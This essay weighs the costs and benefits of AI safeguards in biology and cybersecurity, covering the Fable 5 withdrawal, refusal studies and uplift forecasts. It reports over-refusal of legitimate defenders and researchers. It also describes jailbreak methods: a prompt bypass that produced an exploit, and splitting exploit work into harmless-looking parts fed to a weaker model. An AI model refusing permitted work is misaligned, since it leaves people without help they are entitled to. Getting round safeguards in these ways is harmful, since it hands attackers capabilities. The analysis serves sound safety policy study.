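An anonymous biologist made the critics' strongest case in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published shortly after the launch. The biologist argues that because all technology is dual-use, anyone who wants to restrict AI must show that its balance of benefit and harm is unusually bad, not just that it could help someone do harm. The biologist also points out that the US once controlled cryptography as a munition, and argues that people overrate such restrictions because they mainly remember the ones that lasted.

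The biologist also doubts that Anthropic can meet this burden. Progress in biology depends on slow experiments, so a more intelligent model may add less than its developers expect. Outsiders can't inspect the tests behind the company's warnings, but the biologist checked BioMysteryBench, a general biology benchmark that Anthropic released, and reports finding several errors within an hour, including a question about a "human organ" whose data came from mouse genes. These errors are a reason not to take the biosecurity tests on trust, though they don't prove that those tests are bad.

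Not all of the post's comparisons work. It cites the success of US airline deregulation in 1978, but that law freed fares and routes and left the safety rules in place. The post also mainly criticizes government regulation, which should need stronger justification than a company's decision about its own product, because a legal ban would stop competitors from offering a capability that they could still offer if only one company withheld it.

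Anthropic says it has tested for the difference the critics ask about, which is whether Fable 5 offers a malicious actor more than a textbook or search engine does. It says its assessments show that the model could give such an actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". Its most detailed example concerns adeno-associated viruses, which deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task.

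That result shows that a general-purpose model can now do something new in virology, but it is much weaker evidence of unusual danger. Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and success with therapeutic viruses doesn't show that an attacker could design a harmful one, let alone produce it. The assessments more directly related to weapons may be more convincing, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the results.

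Both sides try to settle the matter by choosing a default. Those who demand proof of harm before any restriction treat H, the expected harm of a dangerous answer, as zero until someone shows otherwise, and those who would block everything until it is proven safe treat B, the value of a lost answer, as zero. Applying the break-even rule requires the best available estimate of each, however rough.

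The strongest argument for Anthropic's block is that Anthropic can lift it within weeks if it proves mistaken, but nobody can undo a successful attack. This supports a broad block at launch, when evidence is scarce. It is a much weaker argument for continuing to block professional research through Fable 5.1 and 5.2. By then Anthropic had had months to measure what the block prevents, and biologists had spent those months working without the best model.

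## Cybersecurity: defenders refused, and a model withdrawn by government order

In cybersecurity, a developer who blocks too much can make attacks more likely, so part of the collateral loss is itself a hazard. If a safeguard refuses to help someone secure a hospital's computers, a flaw that an attacker could use may stay open. Refusing a vaccine researcher, by comparison, slows down a useful project.

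This changes the break-even rule for some requests. Suppose someone asks a model to find a flaw in a widely used program, and an attack through that flaw would do damage D. If the sender is an attacker, the answer raises the chance of the attack by a. If the sender is a defender who will fix or report the flaw, the answer lowers that chance by d. H is then a × D and B is at least d × D. Leaving aside any other benefits, blocking is better when

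p × a × D > (1 − p) × d × D

In biology, the size of the worst outcome can justify blocking a great deal of harmless traffic, but that argument doesn't work for finding software flaws, because higher stakes also make the answer more valuable to defenders. The decision depends on how many senders are attackers and how much the answer helps each side. In a hypothetical example, the answer raises the chance of an attack by 20 percentage points if an attacker gets it and lowers it by two if a defender does. Blocking then lowers the overall risk only if more than one sender in 11 is an attacker. For ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, a defender gains almost nothing from the answer, so the case for blocking is as strong as in biology.

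Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser gives a rough idea of how many vulnerabilities a software maker could miss without special access to a more capable model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped uncover 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. The two figures aren't a controlled comparison, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and other tools might have found some of the 271. Mozilla itself had special access, so it lost nothing to the public model's safeguards.

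Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for many websites, tested Mythos on its own live code. The model could combine several minor bugs and write code to test whether an attacker could exploit them. Defenders need such tests to decide what to fix first, but code that exploits a flaw is also what attackers want most.

### Refusals at a defense competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Scale AI measured how often models refuse defenders. They used 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The researchers also counted answers as refusals if they gave only generic guidance and avoided usable details. By this measure, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%,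 GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

The refusals fell mostly on tasks that involve an attacker's methods:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways into a computer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the overall refusal rate implies that the first group contained only about 5% of the conversations and the second all the rest. The requests with alarming words may have asked for riskier things. They also account for only about one refusal in eight, so fixing the models' reaction to those words would leave most of the refusals in place.

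Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals from the listed words and any claims of authorisation, and did little better than chance (0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The models therefore seem to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones overall. This is harder to correct than a reaction to single words, because a defender's request does resemble an attacker's.

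Students who said they were authorised, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for everyone else. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison of words, because the tasks stayed the same. Half of the requests with both an alarming word and a claim of authorisation were refused, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

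Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, since attackers also pretend to be security researchers. Because a model cannot check the claim, it is reasonable for a model to ignore it. Refusing more often in response to the claim makes sense only if attackers make it more often than defenders do. That may be true among the general public, but the extra refusals still punish honest users for explaining themselves. RefusalBench found the same pattern in biology, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more harmless prompts when told that the user was a credentialed researcher.

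All three models date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe current systems. The data also contain no real attackers, so they can't show how much harm the same caution prevented. Campbell and colleagues are probably right that refusals do more harm when an AI agent does the defending. A student can reword a refused question, but an agent that meets a refusal halfway through cleaning up a break-in may leave the system exposed.

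### Four categories of security work

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to check its security), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block for the general public |
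| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, studying how malware works, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from false positives |

Anthropic prohibits the first group because it offers attackers far more than defenders (a is much larger than d). It concedes that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, such as hiding from detection software. The second group is everyday work for security professionals. Anthropic blocks it because only the sender's identity and authorisation distinguish a legitimate test from a break-in, and expects to keep blocking it until it can better limit access to people it trusts.

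The rule on finding flaws was sensible in principle but hard to apply. Attackers gain little when Fable 5 finds a flaw that many other models could also find, so letting it find and fix such flaws mostly helps defenders. But a classifier can't easily tell from a request to check a program whether the model will find a simple mistake or a flaw that only a top expert would notice, because the two requests can look identical.

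The safeguards also blocked some requests in the benign category. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO soon after the launch that Fable 5 had passed routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to the older model. But the safeguards blocked no computer security questions in the 120-question test from the same month. They apparently allowed textbook questions but stopped practical work, so a quiz is a poor measure of what defenders lost.

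### From launch to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and on the same day gave a small number of trusted partners Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. A person close to the company, cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Amazon researchers then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

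After the government learned of Amazon's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on June 12. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to apply for a license before providing Mythos or Fable models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That included foreign citizens living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. The department used an "is-informed letter", which imposes a license requirement directly on one company.

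The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved US organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

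### What the bypass gave an attacker

During the suspension, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. It found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which the safeguards blocked as a precaution.

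Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. If the result is right, the reported bypass gave an attacker almost no uplift, because the attacker could have used Kimi K2.7 instead. A US export order doesn't stop Chinese intelligence from using a Chinese model. But the tests covered only what Amazon had reported, so they couldn't rule out someone extending the technique to Fable 5's more dangerous abilities.

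To get the model back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

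The fix reduced the hazard too little to justify the lost capability. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so a blocked attacker could still get them. Programmers whose work had nothing to do with security also lost some of Fable 5's help. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that a filter tuned to one known technique does not stop techniques that nobody has found yet. The fix was still worth making, mainly because it helped end the suspension, and a few more false alarms hurt users much less than having no Fable 5 at all.

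### The dispute over the order

The administration's stated concern was that the models would be diverted into the wrong hands. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, relays a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter pointed to use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. A senior official gave a second reason in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, complaining that Anthropic had lost the administration's trust by being unwilling to address the concerns.

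A better argument for the order than either of these statements is that, as with the broad biology block, a suspension, unlike a successful attack, is easy to reverse. By Anthropic's account, the underlying model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials learned within three days of the launch that somebody had got past its safeguards, and they couldn't know right away how much further the technique would go. The argument weakens with each day of testing, however, and it doesn't take long to check whether less capable models can do the same thing.

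Anthropic replied that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that no capable model could stay on the market if one minor bypass justified withdrawal. The company wanted the government to have a role, but through a lasting and transparent process that applies equally to all leading developers. Lutnick's letter provided no such process, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not disclosed the order publicly.

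Dozens of security experts and executives asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order could slow the people who find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama, told Stokel-Walker that banks and other critical infrastructure should be scanning their own systems with the best AI available. He added that the United States harms its own security if it leaves its allies' infrastructure with weaker tools. That harm would remain even if Anthropic could apply the order as written, to foreigners only.

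The experts' argument is much stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Fable 5 already blocked penetration testing, exploit writing and the search for difficult flaws, and sent those requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout. Defenders therefore lost little when Fable 5 was withdrawn. Organisations using Mythos 5 lost much more, and some waited two weeks or longer to get it back.

### The exchange rate the order implied

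Most of the collateral loss from Fable 5's withdrawal was outside security, because the order also removed the model's help with writing, mathematics and ordinary programming. Suppose, using invented figures, that people used Fable 5 for ten million sessions a day and that each was worth ten cents more than a session with the next best model. The loss would be $1 million a day, or $18 million over 18 days. Suspending the model would make sense if it prevented at least $18 million of expected harm, such as a 1% chance of an attack costing $1.8 billion.

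It isn't absurd for a government to believe that about a model that attackers can fully unlock, but it is very hard to believe about a bypass that reproduces what Haiku 4.5 can do. The order was therefore justified only if the technique had a realistic chance of leading to something much worse. The delay to defenders' work adds to the $18 million and also reduces the harm prevented, since some flaws stayed open longer.

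The comparison also has to include less drastic measures. Anthropic could have sent every security-related request to Opus 4.8 while it investigated, as it already did with most biology requests, and kept Fable 5 running for everything else. A bypass might have worked against that broader block too, but a request has to look much more innocent to get past it. If the broader block had removed nine tenths of the danger, the full suspension's only added benefit would have been removing the last tenth. With the invented figures, and if security requests made up a small part of the traffic, removing that tenth would still have had to be worth nearly $18 million to justify the suspension.

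It is unclear whether anyone in the government made a comparison like this. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Other departments could have used such a review to point out what banks, hospitals and other defenders would lose. The Commerce Department acted under a 2018 export-control law that was not written for AI.

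Lutnick's later decisions also referred to diversion risk. Axios reports that the department evaluated "diversion risks" before it allowed the partial return of Mythos 5, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes similar wording from the final withdrawal of the restrictions. A test of diversion risk measures H but not B. The first exemption went to approved US organisations, so officials may have considered the benefits informally, but there is no sign that they estimated the loss before imposing it.

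The order applied only to foreign persons, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. Swire believes the administration wanted to block everyone and used export controls as the available legal tool. If Swire is wrong, officials may have traded capability for safety without realising how many people would lose access.

The government got more from the order than a new classifier. Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may prevent more harm than the suspension did, but some extended work Anthropic was already doing with the government, so it is hard to say how much the order added.

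### A scale for safeguard failures

Part of the dispute was about how serious the bypass was, and the AI industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational only, to CJS-4, which is critical. It combines scores on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools that already exist?
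- **Breadth:** for how many different attacks does the same technique work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker learn the technique?

The scores are added together. Anthropic intends the scale to be roughly logarithmic, so that each level is several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them, which suits expected harm because it is a product of severity and likelihood. A capability gain of zero gives CJS-0 whatever the other answers, just as multiplying by zero would.

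Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that leads a model to find it today scores zero, because every security scanner detects it.

By this measure, Amazon's bypass would probably rate CJS-0, since widely available models could do everything in the report. That result is reasonable, but Anthropic proposed the scale just after a dispute in which it had made the same argument. The draft leans towards caution in letting raters raise a jailbreak's level but not lower it. They can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because a model has revealed a critical new flaw in common software.

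Measuring capability gain against existing tools is the right way to estimate H for one company's failure. But when many companies use this method, every powerful model released with weak safeguards makes everyone else's failures look less serious. The scale also covers only the hazard, so a government that knew a jailbreak was CJS-2 would still need to estimate how much useful work each possible response would stop.

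### Permission to look for flaws

Within about two months of publishing its rule on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic changed it. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, may search for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company still blocks searches in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that users receive. Defenders usually have their own source code and attackers often don't, so the new rule separates the two groups better than the old one did. It is also easier to apply, because a classifier can detect which kind of file the user has sent. However, it blocks searches by people who have to secure old software without its source code, and Anthropic concedes that some searches in compiled programs are legitimate.

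The new permission accounts for part of the 60% cut in cybersecurity false positives. Some of the rest comes from better detection or a looser setting on benign work such as secure coding and incident response. Anthropic also expects users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than the less capable Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the stronger model.

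The capability tests support letting the public search for flaws while blocking exploits. In one test on open-source software, the underlying model made some progress in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5. Opus 5 was already free to search source code, so blocking the search for flaws would have withheld little that an attacker couldn't get from it. But when given known crashes in an old version of Firefox, the underlying model produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5, so blocking exploits withholds a lot more.

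That may not stay true. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The original rule was meant to keep these flaws from the public, but they are also the ones defenders most need help with. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs in Firefox as its predecessor.

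### How well the remaining blocks work

Anthropic has published more about missed attacks in cybersecurity than in biology. Its system card reports that Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did, even though it produced fewer false positives. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

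Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for known flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it obtained one by splitting the job into harmless-looking parts and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. A classifier that judges each request separately can't easily stop this, because most of the parts are requests programmers make every day. Blocking them all would also block a large share of ordinary coding, and Anthropic thinks the weaker model could probably have carried out the attacks unaided.

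These results make the 60% figure easier to trust than the 85% cut in biology. However, the robustness tests don't count vulnerability searches as failures, because Anthropic now permits them, so the tests don't measure any extra danger from the new permission.

A coding benchmark directly measures how much the remaining safeguards reduce capability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9% of tasks and Fable 5.1 completed 55.8%. The two are the same model, but Opus 4.8 took over the tasks where Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervened. On this test of general coding, the safeguards therefore seem to eliminate about one in 12 of the model's successes. People who mostly write security software would probably see a larger loss.

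That loss affects Anthropic as well. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60%, and Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally robust. If the two reductions are comparable, users now encounter about one sixth as many of these blocks as before September. Penetration testing and exploit writing remain blocked, so professionals who do that work still need a place in Anthropic's trusted access program.

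## How much danger a safeguard removes: trials and forecasts

To estimate H, the expected harm of answering a dangerous request, researchers have to find out how much a model helps an attacker, and then how much that help raises the chance of a successful attack. Counting blocked requests doesn't measure either one. Researchers have studied these questions mostly in biology, using trials for the first and forecasts for the second.

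### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the difference between the groups' results is roughly the most help that a perfect classifier could have taken away from novices like these.

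Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling two rings of DNA, and producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

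Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant when the researchers counted only participants who attended nearly every session.

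The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because the steps follow one another and largely involve the same people, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. In an analysis designed after the results were in, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

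So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into virologists, but it can't rule out that they doubled the odds of success.

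The participants' experience helps explain the result. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and novices couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model would need a photograph of unhealthy cells to diagnose the problem.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants got a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. The trial also did not include trained biologists, who may gain more from AI because they can spot its mistakes.

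The models tested in the trial were already old when the results appeared. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's researchers notes that four leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million. The researcher suggests running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. This could work for a hosted model, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a danger, but not for a model whose weights are public.

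### Planning trials with stronger models

Developers mostly use a faster method, in which people write a plan and experts grade it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an early trial in which researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, had 45 participants plan a biological attack. The groups with AI did not score significantly higher than those with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), however, reports that people using Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans for acquiring a weapon, with far fewer critical failures, than people using only the internet.

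The next year Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had PhD-level training but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic gives the average number of critical failures, out of a possible 18:

| Model used | Participants | Average critical failures |
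|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced. This suggests that such small trials are noisy, although its users also had three days instead of four to complete their 16 hours. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

Any one of these failures would ruin the whole procedure, so a plan with four fails just as surely as a plan with seven. The danger depends on whether an attacker could find and fix the last few errors, which a written plan doesn't reveal. The drop from 6.6 to 4.3 failures therefore doesn't mean that the danger rose by a third.

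Anthropic also measures uplift against the tools available in 2023. That baseline is useful for tracking AI progress, but it overstates H, which depends on the tools attackers have today.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced AI user. It reports that all five got considerable help with planning a catastrophic attack, but none produced a plan without critical gaps. The results of a harmless exercise were more worrying. Six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered disease of rice. Two of the three pairs led by general biologists beat all three pairs led by plant-disease specialists, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

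Six pairs are too few to prove that the model made up for missing expertise. If specialist knowledge made no difference, general biologists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. But specialists would normally have a large advantage on a task like this, and the results showed no sign of one.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It rated the catastrophic risk from new weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model". In September Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. The Mythos 5 system card states that the safeguards "significantly reduce" this risk but gives no figure, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how much risk is removed for a given loss of capability.

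Outside checks help only a little. A panel from the consulting firm Deloitte tested Mythos 5 and agreed that it was more capable than Mythos Preview, but Anthropic published only a summary of the panel's findings. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that outside testers' access varies between companies, that companies often decide what the testers may examine, and that no rule requires developers to act on the findings.

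Some evidence also comes from real use. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that between December and August Anthropic disrupted five cases in which its models might have supported weapons development. Two involved research on making dangerous viruses more dangerous. Anthropic does not regard the cases as a sign of an imminent attack, but it warns that researchers linked to hostile states "routinely evade our access controls". Safeguards may therefore be least effective against the people most able to use the capabilities they restrict.

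### Forecasting an epidemic

Trials don't give the probability of an attack, so that figure has to come from judgment. In a survey published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

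| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4% forecast assumes that developers keep the weights of the leading models private and protect those models against jailbreaks, and that major economies require companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. One company's classifier therefore accounts for only part of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4%. The starting point is also far from anything seen in a laboratory. In the 2025 trial, about one novice in 20 completed the core tasks, which were meant to be simpler than making influenza.

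OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists by April 2025, although most respondents to the survey that produced the 1.5% figure hadn't expected that until after 2030. Taken literally, their forecasts imply that the risk has already risen fivefold, to 1.5%. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later survey of 77 experts and forecasters, whose median estimate for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%. People seem to be more alarmed by a capability when it is hypothetical than once it exists.

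Parry and colleagues also asked their respondents to predict the results of the novice trial. The median prediction was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. After learning the real results, respondents who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The medians don't show how much respondents disagreed. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap.

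### From probability to acceptable loss

These figures are still enough for a rough calculation. The safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario lower the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, or by 0.85 percentage points. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the lowest number that counts in the survey, the safeguards save an average of 850 lives a year. At $8 million per life, that is worth $6.8 billion a year:

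0.0085 × 100,000 × $8 million = $6.8 billion

The value per life comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the novice trial, estimates the risk from lone attackers by multiplying four factors: how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. If AI taught another 10% of science graduates to make influenza and also helped them plan an attack, Righetti's estimate of the yearly risk would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This increase is close to the survey's, but Righetti drew partly on forecasts and expert interviews, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

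No study has measured how much of the $6.8 billion one developer's safeguard contributes, so the table starts from an invented share of 10%. It then makes the share and the fall in probability ten times smaller. The last column replaces 100,000 deaths with 2.5 million, Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes off.

| Fall in yearly risk | Developer's share | Value per year, 100,000 deaths | Value per year, 2.5 million deaths |
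|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 points | 10% | $680 million | $17 billion |
| 0.85 points | 1% | $68 million | $1.7 billion |
| 0.085 points | 10% | $68 million | $1.7 billion |
| 0.085 points | 1% | $6.8 million | $170 million |

Each amount is the largest yearly loss of useful work that the safeguard could justify. The highest is 2,500 times the lowest, and an informed person could defend every input. If the safeguard blocks 100 million harmless requests a year, it is worth having on the most alarming assumptions as long as the average blocked request costs its sender less than $170. On the mildest assumptions, that limit falls to seven cents.

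Some cases are clear even with that range. When a fallback gives a student nearly as good an answer, the loss may be only a few cents, and the block is justified at almost every value in the table. But if a drug researcher loses a day's work, worth several hundred dollars, the block isn't justified even at $170 unless such requests are much more dangerous than average. They probably are, which is why it is so hard to make decisions about professional research from totals like these.

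### What other models change

The developer's share depends mostly on what an attacker could use instead. BioTIER found that a model anyone can download would answer 95% of its risky prompts. If such a model gave attackers nine tenths of the help they would get from a stricter company's model, that company's safeguard could remove only the remaining tenth. A share of 10% would then fall to 1%, and the acceptable loss from $680 million to $68 million.

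Each company's share of the benefit also depends on what its competitors do. If five companies offer equally good models, the first to add a strict safeguard prevents almost nothing, because attackers can use the other four. The last to add one removes the only remaining option and could claim nearly the whole benefit. Dividing the credit equally is fair, but a company that wants to know what its own safeguard achieves has to consider its current competitors. Because good open-weight models now exist, the first condition behind the survey's 0.4% no longer holds.

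A model well ahead of the rest changes the result in the other direction. Anthropic makes this case for Fable 5, which it says outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Suppose such a leader's safeguard accounts for half of the benefit, but only for the four months that SecureBio estimates open-weight models need to catch up. It would then be worth about $1.1 billion:

$6.8 billion × 0.5 × 4/12 = $1.1 billion

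This is probably too generous, because a four-month delay prevents deaths only if governments use the time, for example to introduce DNA screening. The leader's refusals also hinder scientists more than its competitors' refusals do. A lead is therefore a good reason to adopt strict safeguards that expire, and to review them whenever a comparable model appears.

### Extreme outcomes

These calculations all use the average number of deaths, and some people think averages give too little weight to the worst outcomes. A hazard that kills 1,000 people every year and one with a yearly chance of one in 100,000 of killing 100 million both kill 1,000 people a year on average. But the second could overwhelm hospitals, food supplies and governments at once, causing further harm that the initial death count leaves out. Societies that recover from small disasters may not recover from the largest ones.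 Households buy fire insurance for a similar reason, paying more than their average loss to avoid ruin.

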